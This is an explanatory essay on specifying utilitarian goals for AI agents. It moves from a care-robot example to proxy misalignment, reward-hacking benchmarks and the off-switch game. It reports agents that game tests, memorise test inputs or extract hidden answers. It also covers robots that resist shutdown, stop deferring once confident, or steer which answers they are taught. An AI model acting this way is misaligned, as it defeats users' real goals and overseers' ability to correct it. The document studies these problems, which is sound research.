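| Her wish to avoid ambulances counts | 5 | 18 | 0.22 | Wait |
| Only harm on the first day counts | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | Wait |

If three-quarters of the harm from an unnecessary ambulance call falls on the crew and a patient elsewhere, a robot that considers only its own patient will call an ambulance on very little evidence. Roff distinguishes an agent-neutral standpoint, which gives everyone equal weight, from an agent-relative one, which lets an agent give more weight to those close to it. A hospital might well prefer a robot that puts its own patients first, but such a robot is not utilitarian.

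Unlike a care robot, an agent that plans housing for a region also affects how many people there will be, so its goal has to specify whether to maximise total or average welfare. A town of 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each has a total of 10,000, while a town of 20,000 people with a welfare of 1 each has a total of 20,000. An agent that maximises the total prefers the larger town, and one that maximises the average prefers the smaller. Taken to its extreme, maximising the total implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

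The measure of welfare matters because pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences can differ. Suppose the patient dreads ambulances and has told the robot so. If welfare is pleasure, the harm of a needless call is an unpleasant hour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the call also goes against her firm wish, and the harm might rise from 2 to 5. Some theories count only the preferences a person would have if she were well informed. If she dreads ambulances because she wrongly believes she would have to pay for them, her wish doesn't count under those theories, and the harm falls back to 2.

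The period works like an extreme form of discounting. Suppose that 6 of the 18 units of harm come on the first day and the other 12 over a year of slow recovery. A developer who scores the robot at midnight on the first day gives those 12 units no weight.

Finally, the robot needs an exchange rate between lost sleep and lost health. Giving it two objectives, "protect health" and "let people sleep", doesn't remove this need because, as Roff points out, an agent with several objectives still needs a principled way to choose when they conflict. Always ranking health first would provide one, but the robot would then call at a probability of one in a million.

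### A condition to reach or a quantity to maximise

In everyday speech, a goal is usually something one either achieves or doesn't. The same is true in automated planning, where a program searches for a series of steps that leads to a state where some condition holds. A utilitarian goal is instead a quantity, and more of it is always better.

A condition can stand in for a utility function if the agent scores 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. Expected utility is then the probability of meeting the condition. Suppose the care robot's goal is "no ill person goes without help", and the probability that the person is ill is 0.2. Calling is certain to meet the condition and waiting meets it with a probability of 0.8, so the robot calls. It would call at any probability of illness above zero, because needless calls don't violate the condition. The designer might therefore add "and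 nobody is woken for nothing". Now calling succeeds with a probability of 0.2 and waiting with a probability of 0.8, so the robot waits. Under the longer condition the two mistakes are equally bad, so the robot calls only when the probability of illness is above 0.5. Each version fixes the ratio between the losses from the two mistakes without stating it, and a designer who thinks only in conditions may never notice.

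An agent whose goal is a condition, such as having made 1,000 paper clips, can stop once it is certain the condition is met, while an agent that must make as many as possible can never stop. But if the first agent is uncertain of its count and maximises the probability of having made 1,000, a recount that raises this probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is always worth making. To stop, it needs a further condition, such as "be at least 99% sure". Roff suggests something similar for learning agents, a signal that the agent has had enough reward, though she expects the mathematics to be challenging.

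A utilitarian cannot accept "enough" as part of the criterion of rightness, because further gains in welfare always matter, however high the total already is. Targets can still be part of a good decision procedure. For example, a hospital could tell its robot to answer every request within five minutes because robots with that target do more good than robots that weigh up each request.

### How much clarity is enough

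The agent does not need exact answers to all four questions. Suppose nobody has told the care robot the cost *c* of a needless call. With a probability of illness of 0.2, calling has an expected cost of 0.8*c* and waiting has an expected cost of 3.6. Calling is better whenever

0.8c < 3.6, or c < 4.5

so the robot only has to know that a needless call costs less than 4.5 units. It can make the best choice on its evidence without knowing whether the figure is 1 or 4.

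If the probability of illness is *p*, calling is better when c < 18p / (1 − p). Suppose the hospital's staff agree that *c* is between 1 and 4. Whatever the value of *c* in that range, the robot should wait if *p* is below about 0.05 and call if *p* is above about 0.18. The staff's disagreement affects the decision only between these two probabilities. At 0.1, for example, calling is better if *c* is below 2, so the staff will have to decide whether it is, or the robot will have to assign a probability to each possible value of *c*.

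A mistake about *c* also does little harm when *c* is near the limit. If *c* is really 5 and the robot calls at a probability of 0.2, its expected loss is 4.0 when it could have been 3.6. If *c* is really 20, the same decision has an expected loss of 16. The robot therefore needs good evidence that *c* isn't very large more than it needs a precise estimate.

How clear the goal must be also depends on the robot's options, and a goal that is clear enough to choose between two actions may be too vague for three. Suppose the robot can also ask a neighbour to check on the person, at a cost of 1 if the person is well and 8, because of the delay, if the person is ill. The expected cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so calling an ambulance is now the best option only if *c* is below 3.

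### The robot that leaves to recharge

A goal can also be precise and wrong. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* describes a medical robot that serves three patients in separate rooms. Moving drains its battery, and once it starts recharging it cannot stop until the battery is full. A patient might request a glass of water or resuscitation. Patients don't transmit how urgent their requests are, because they would be tempted to exaggerate, so the robot relies on known probabilities for the tasks. It is rewarded for completing tasks and penalized for running out of power.

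A robot may leave a patient who needs resuscitation even if its reward for saving a life is larger than its penalty for an empty battery. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate the patient but not to reach the charger afterwards, and there is a 0.9 chance that two other patients will need resuscitating later. If each success is worth 100 and the penalty is 20, acting now is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and recharging is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the robot leaves to recharge. Raising the reward for resuscitation doesn't help, because it makes the later cases more valuable too.

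In their paper, Baum, Hermanns and Speith conclude that such a robot needs explicit constraints that rule out some decisions and enforce others. Their first reason is that at least some ethicists would say the robot ought to save the patient in front of it. Their second is that even an ethicist who disagreed would probably not want anyone to build this robot, because people who saw it leave the patient would stop trusting it.

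These reasons call for different fixes. Lost trust is a consequence: if patients stop asking robots for help, their welfare falls, and a utility function that covers only tasks and batteries omits this loss. Adding a loss of more than 100 for abandoning a patient would keep the robot in the room, and the calculation would still be utilitarian. According to the paper, adjusting the utilities might be all a complete moral agent needs if morality is a matter of consequences, because such an agent would take the effects on trust into account. The other reason is an objection to utilitarianism itself. If the robot should stay even when leaving would save more lives and harm nobody's trust, no change to the utilities is enough, and a constraint has to override the expected-utility calculation. With that constraint, the robot in the example saves one life instead of an average of 1.8.

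### When the goal leaves something out

The robot's utilities are a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an agent optimises a proxy that includes only some of the things its user values.

In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the user cares about. The user's utility U rises with every attribute. A shared resource limits which states are possible. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

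Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each.

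| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because users get something scarce in exchange for something plentiful. True utility peaks when all four attributes equal 5. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers true utility, which ends below its starting value. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers true utility by nearly 2 units.

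Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score better, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Their main theorem shows that it is one when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it does not extend to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, completely optimising a proxy that leaves something out eventually drives true utility to that level or below, provided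 that any one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, disaster is not guaranteed, because the robot can maximise some proxy while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

For a utilitarian, the attributes could be the welfare of different people, and the omitted attribute could be the welfare of someone the designer forgot. Whether the theorem applies then depends on how one person's welfare trades off against another's. If each unit of welfare taken from the forgotten person always became one unit for somebody else, the total would never fall and the theorem would not apply. If each extra unit for the others takes more of a shared resource than the last, as is usually the case with food, money and medical attention, the forgotten person loses more and more for each unit the others gain, and the total can fall without limit.

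The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops. A recommendation system that stopped when its proxy reached 10 would have done as much good as possible. But somebody has to know when to stop it, and the proxy keeps rising past that point.

The paper's remedies for this problem assume the same compactness condition, along with smooth functions, diminishing returns in U and rising costs in C. One remedy is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the example, however, revenue and engagement cannot grow if diversity and well-being are held at 7, so the robot would do nothing. It would also have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about.

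The user can also replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. The proof that this works requires an efficient robot, one that wastes nothing it takes, because there is no guarantee if the robot may wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The user chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the proxy, meaning those that add the most utility per extra unit of resource. Each step raises true utility as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the user's reactions. In the example, the right proxy at the start consists of the scarce attributes, revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the user should stop the robot.

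Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each interval the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5, and trading engagement against well-being brings those to 5 as well, so the system reaches the true maximum of 20. In the general case, the process provably converges on the best feasible state. The user never has to write down the whole utility function, but at every stage they have to recognise which of the things they value most needs to increase, including those they cannot measure.

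A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or move on to the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives a twentieth of that reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets the best average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, if a hospital gave its robot a small bonus for every minute its battery was well charged, the robot might never leave the charger.

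### Agents that satisfy the scorer

An agent is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Recent measurements of reward hacking come mostly from programming, where automatic tests serve as a proxy for what the user wants, as described in a written specification.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was largest on long tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test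 inputs, though most cases were less blatant. The gap also includes honest failures to make the features work together, so it probably overstates deliberate gaming.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by altering tests to contradict the specification. If the correct answer was 2, a test might accept only 3. The researchers told the agents to put the specification first, so any program that passed had violated it. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. In general, the more capable models cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. The two results are compatible because a strong programmer can write code that passes both visible and hidden tests,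 but nobody can honestly pass a test that contradicts the specification.

The evidence is mixed on whether stating the goal more clearly helps prevent cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instructions. On the larger software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even under strict instructions, but 9% of the time when Zhong and colleagues also let it end the task by asking for human help.

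*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in seven more recent agents. Each agent had to build a statistical model from data that contained a planted shortcut. In one task, for example, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's result instead of predicting it. This raised the public score but failed on new users. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% in the half of the runs where the instructions mentioned only the score, and those agents arguably did what they were told. It was still 54.0% in the other half, where the instructions explicitly warned against shortcuts of this kind.

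Misunderstanding does not explain much of this, because six of the seven agents showed in most of their hacked runs that they had noticed the problem. The difference from GPT-5 may arise because the most effective instructions described the goal and also gave the agent an acceptable alternative to passing the test. With only a warning against shortcuts, the agent still has the same score to raise. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

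Evaluators face the same specification problem when they measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

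| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest because the evaluators have to decide what counts as success. A designer makes the same decision when choosing a utility function.

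### Whether a reward maximiser is a utilitarian

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to accumulate as much reward as it can. Roff argues that such an agent is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges every act by the pleasure it produces. Both choose actions to maximise the value of the consequences. Both also rely on a non-moral signal, pleasure for the utilitarian and reward for the agent, to avoid defining "good" in terms of itself.

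If Roff is right, reward hacking is a new form of an old problem. Bentham thought that a simple game is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure, and a reward maximiser likewise treats equal rewards as equally good, however they come about. In 1974 Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would supply any pleasure its user wanted, and he thought hedonists would have to plug in. Roff compares this with Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's finding that learning agents will tamper with their own inputs if they can.

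But maximising one's own reward has the structure of egoism, which in Gips's formula means giving everyone else a weight of zero. Roff writes that utilitarianism is "not a doctrine of egoism", but several of her examples are egoistic. In one, a utilitarian picks the option that will give *her* the most pleasure. In another, a person jumps a queue because going first benefits him more. An act utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone behind him, and would ask who loses if she plugs herself into the experience machine. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal has usually done nothing for anyone else's welfare, so the tampering has no merit under utilitarianism.

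A reward maximiser is utilitarian only if its reward tracks the welfare of everyone affected, without favouring the near future. Roff considers the objection that "utility" means different things in mathematics and in ethics, and replies that the mathematical concept came from Bentham through economics and kept the same content. That history is real, but it doesn't determine what a particular agent's reward measures, because a programmer can reward an agent for anything a computer can record. A robot rewarded for each quiet hour on the ward would learn to leave people undisturbed, whether or not they were ill, and another robot could use the same algorithm to learn to help them.

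Research practice supports this reply. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make learning agents behave ethically and found that the largest group did so by changing the reward function. They classified about as many of the projects under deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) as under consequentialism, and a few under virtue ethics. The consequentialist group may be too large, because they put papers there by default if the papers mentioned no rules or norms. In one example, the agent plays a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong, a standard that doesn't involve summing welfare.

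Part of Roff's argument holds, because reinforcement learning does share one feature with utilitarianism. It allows anything with a numerical value to be traded off against anything else with one. Suppose the vegan player loses 10 points for eating a ghost. If eating one would gain it 11 points, it eats the ghost, because a maximiser accepts a finite penalty when the gain is larger. A designer who wants a real prohibition must make the penalty larger than any possible gain or remove the option.

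## Acting when the goal is uncertain

A designer may have to release the care robot before anyone has settled how bad a needless ambulance call is. Suppose the staff think it costs either 1 or 4 units of welfare and find the two figures equally likely. The robot can treat this like any other unknown and average over the candidate utility functions as well as over the outcomes:

EV(a) = Σᵤ P(u) Σₒ P(o | a, s) × u(o)

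Here P(u) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function. The average loss from a needless call is 2.5. If the probability of illness is 0.1, calling has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so the robot waits.

A robot with a fixed figure of 2.5 would do the same. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that in any MDP where the agent cannot learn more about its reward, replacing the candidate reward functions with their average leaves its behaviour unchanged.

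The uncertainty starts to matter when the robot can learn, for example by asking a head nurse who knows the right figure. If she answers 1, the robot will call, with an expected loss of 0.9. If she answers 4, it will wait, with an expected loss of 1.8. The average is 1.35, which is 0.45 lower than the expected loss from waiting without asking. This difference is the value of information, and the robot should ask if asking adds a loss smaller than that.

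The designer has to supply a probability for each candidate, though there is no record of how often a given utility function has turned out to be right. The robot also needs evidence that helps distinguish the candidates, such as an answer that would be less likely if the other figure were true. Finally, the candidates need a common scale. The second candidate assigns a loss of 4 to a needless call and 18 to a missed illness. Dividing both losses by four would not change any decision based on that candidate alone, but it would change the average losses to 1 for a needless call and 11.25 for a missed illness. The expected loss would then be 0.9 for calling and 1.125 for waiting, so the robot would call.

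### The off-switch game

An agent that maximises a fixed utility function usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve much once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason. In their game, a robot aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know how much a particular action would add to it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

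Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human always decides correctly.

| | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The same is true for other figures. If the action is worth U, deferring to a human who always judges correctly yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The average of that is at least as high as the average of U, which the robot gets by acting without deferring, and at least as high as 0, which it gets by doing nothing. It is higher than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

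The argument works only if the human's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whether the action was good or bad, waiting would lead at random to either acting or being off, so its expected value couldn't exceed that of the better option.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

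which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. That limit is also the probability that the robot does harm if it acts alone. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is good with a probability *p* above 0.5, the robot defers only while *e* is below 1 − p. In other words, it defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 95% sure will override a person who is wrong one time in ten. Sometimes that is what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

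People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the paper also models a human who lets the action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). The larger β is, the more erratic the human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the robot's gain from the information in the human's choice, so it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random.

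Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matched the evidence. A robot made artificially more uncertain ignores good evidence and is less useful to people, and the loss in value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent stops deferring

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, which researchers also call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a human and a robot both work towards the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know what that reward is and has to learn about it from the human's behaviour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how the robot interprets the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off has the higher reward.

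But an agent that learns eventually becomes confident, and then it has little reason to defer. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an uncertain agent may prefer to learn what it can by observing people and then act on that knowledge without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, in which the robot learns only from the human's decision. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then choose for itself.

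If the robot's confidence is justified, overriding people does little harm, because the robot makes fewer mistakes than they do. But a robot that started with the wrong set of candidate goals can become just as confident. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paper clips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask people which colour they prefer, but it would have no reason to ask whether they want paper clips.

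Carey (2017) gives a numerical example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. The robot considers both preferences equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases it loses 50 units, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

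A shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preference, as the method requires, but continuing looks better than shutting down under both possibilities it considers. Hard-coding the robot to obey the command does help, because the human can order the safe action first and then shutdown. A sound robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations where the command works, it will. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down for no reason, and a reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain. He argues that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, because it is unrealistic to expect the robot's whole prior and reward model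 to be error-free.

Fully updated deference is the objection that an agent's uncertainty about its goals doesn't keep it open to correction after it has learned all it can. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that this is not a strong argument against making agents uncertain, though the approach may have other problems. In a comment that helps explain the disagreement, the researcher Paul Christiano says that because of this limit, designers still need a learning procedure that would find the right values with unlimited data. Many researchers expect that to be very hard and had hoped that an agent open to correction would make it unnecessary. The objection is therefore strong against uncertainty as a substitute for getting the values right, but much weaker against uncertainty as a safeguard while the agent is still learning.

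An agent that is uncertain about its goal might still refuse to defer to a human. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that the case for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that a realistic agent could be certain of this.

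He also notes that agents following Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, may avoid information because it could mislead them. In the off-switch game, for example, with the risk function r(p) = p² and a human who errs 30% of the time, such an agent values acting at −2.8, deferring at about −0.5 and switching itself off at 0. It therefore switches itself off without asking the human, even though deferring has an expected value of 3. That is safe in this game, but it would be dangerous if doing nothing meant leaving an ill person on the floor.

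Neth's second reason is that the agent may misunderstand the human. In a version of an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will turn down a hotel she doesn't want. If Rob mistakes her yes for a no, or the reverse, with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. A misunderstanding rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

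### The goal as a hidden fact

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the right ethical utility function as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP, an MDP in which the agent receives only evidence about the state. Asking a question is then an ordinary action that carries a penalty and gives the agent an observation that may change its later decisions.

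The philosopher Stuart Armstrong based the Cake or Death problem on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two views, one on which baking cakes for people is right and one on which killing them is right. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is right, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right. The wrong choice scores 0. Baking therefore has an expected value of 0.5, and killing has an expected value of 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion first, which doesn't lower the score and settles which view is right. Asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

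If asking reduced utility by more than 0.5 units, however, the agent would kill three people on a 50% chance that this was the goal, because the utility function that rewards baking doesn't penalise killing. If killing scored −10 when baking was right, its expected value would fall to −3.5 and the agent would bake the cake. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects people only if the candidate utility functions penalise mistakes according to how bad they are.

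In the second problem, Burning Room, a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the short route has a 0.7 chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot but leaves a 0.05 chance that the object burns. Asking which matters more carries a penalty of 0.5. Without discounting, the paper's values for a room on fire are as follows.

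| | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that when there is a fire, the robot should ask, but at even odds these values make the long route slightly better. The 5.7 for that route is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out their reward function's penalty of 10 for losing the object. With the penalty included, the long route falls to 5.2 and asking is best at 5.35. The difference is small because the long route is a reasonable choice whatever the person prefers, so asking helps only if the robot then goes through the fire. Without a fire, the robot takes the short route and doesn't ask.

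The expected harm of an experiment also limits what the agent will do to learn. Abel and colleagues say that their agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to discover whether such experiments are wrong. But this is true only if the agent already assigns a high enough probability to their being very bad.

### Steering what it will learn

An agent that will adopt whatever values it is taught may try to influence what it is taught. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a problem called Cake or Death. In the simplest version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which give equal weight to baking a cake and killing a person. It expects that if it asks which is right, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5, or killing three people, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average,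 while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each possible future by the values the agent would consider correct in that future, which raises the value of asking to 2.

This remedy does not fix a second version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values will stay evenly split unless it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking lets it kill three people for an expected 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If it could instead make three cakes or kill one person, it would sacrifice some utility to hear the same answer. Armstrong suggests that a capable agent could influence the answers it receives by asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until people are tired.

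The care robot could do this too. Suppose one nurse always rates the harm of a needless call at 1 and another always rates it at 4. If the robot adopts whichever figure it hears, it expects a loss of 0.9 from asking the first nurse and 1.8 from asking the second. It therefore asks the first, although its choice of nurse doesn't change how much harm a needless call does.

Armstrong's proposed condition is that no action should change the agent's expected probability that a given utility function is correct. He calls this conservation of expected ethics:

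E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

The agent can still learn from an honest answer, which may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but before hearing it the agent must expect the new probability to average 0.5. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", it must value cake now. Bayesian agents follow the same rule for factual beliefs, because an agent that knows what conclusion the evidence will support should already believe that conclusion.

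This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is easier. If it thinks each is equally likely to be moral, it expects to choose the easier one and get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is the moral one, it will get only 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the message leaves the probability that cake is moral at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, including "cake is easy". If the agent knows that asking would lead it to reject cake whenever cake is easy, it must already reject cake in that case.

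Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Abel and colleagues avoid the problem in their model by making the correct utility function a hidden fact that influences the answers. A prediction about the answer is then also a prediction about the utility function, so the agent can't expect to hear "cake" without already favouring cake. But the model still has to represent correctly how people answer. A robot that treats a tired nurse's reply to a leading question as reliable evidence will draw the wrong conclusion, even though it has no incentive to seek a misleading answer.

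Armstrong also proposes a different design, in which the agent follows one utility function until it receives an authorised signal and then switches to another. An adjustment cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from the switch, so the agent has no reason to seek or prevent it. The disadvantage is that the agent gives no weight to what its later values will require, so it would sacrifice anything it might value in future for a tiny gain by its current values.

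### Uncertainty between moral theories

So far the candidates have all been utility functions, but the designer may also be unsure whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord are among the philosophers who have studied how to choose under this kind of moral uncertainty. In the framework that Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, take from their work, each theory *t* gives every action a number t(a), its choiceworthiness, which measures how strongly the theory favours the action. The agent also has a credence c(t) in each theory, meaning the probability it assigns to it, or in some applications the share of people who support it. The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

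EC(a) = Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

Szabo and Modgil's main example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could keep dozens of diabetics alive if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. It has a credence of 0.4 in a duty to help people in immediate danger, which scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. Weighting the scores by credence gives an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient.

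That result depends on the 3. If the right room's score under the duty were below 1.5, the robot would save the insulin. But neither theory gives a way to convert a broken duty into units of welfare. Adding up two people's welfare raised the same problem, and comparing theories may be harder, because some only rank actions or prohibit a few absolutely. If the designer represents an absolute ban with a huge negative number, a theory with a credence of 1% can decide every case where it applies, which is a moral version of Pascal's mugging. Rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this but exaggerates small differences, as it did with the two soups.

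Voting avoids the need for a common scale. The simplest method is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but this repeats the mistake of choosing the drug most likely to be best for Jill's patient. In a Borda count, each theory gives an action one point for every alternative it ranks lower, and the agent weights these points by its credence in the theory. If theory A, with a credence of 0.6, ranks X above Y, and theory B, with a credence of 0.4, ranks Y above X, then X wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If there is also an option Z that A ranks last and B ranks between Y and X, then Y gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points and X gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Adding Z changes the decision from X to Y, even though neither theory ranks Z first.

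In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence placed in it, and they can bargain as well as vote. The utilitarian delegates might give up a decision that affects little welfare in return for support on one that affects a lot. Bargaining lets strength of preference count without a direct comparison of the theories' numbers. The designer still has to choose the bargaining rules, and different rules can produce different decisions from the same delegates.

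### Adjusting credences to the context

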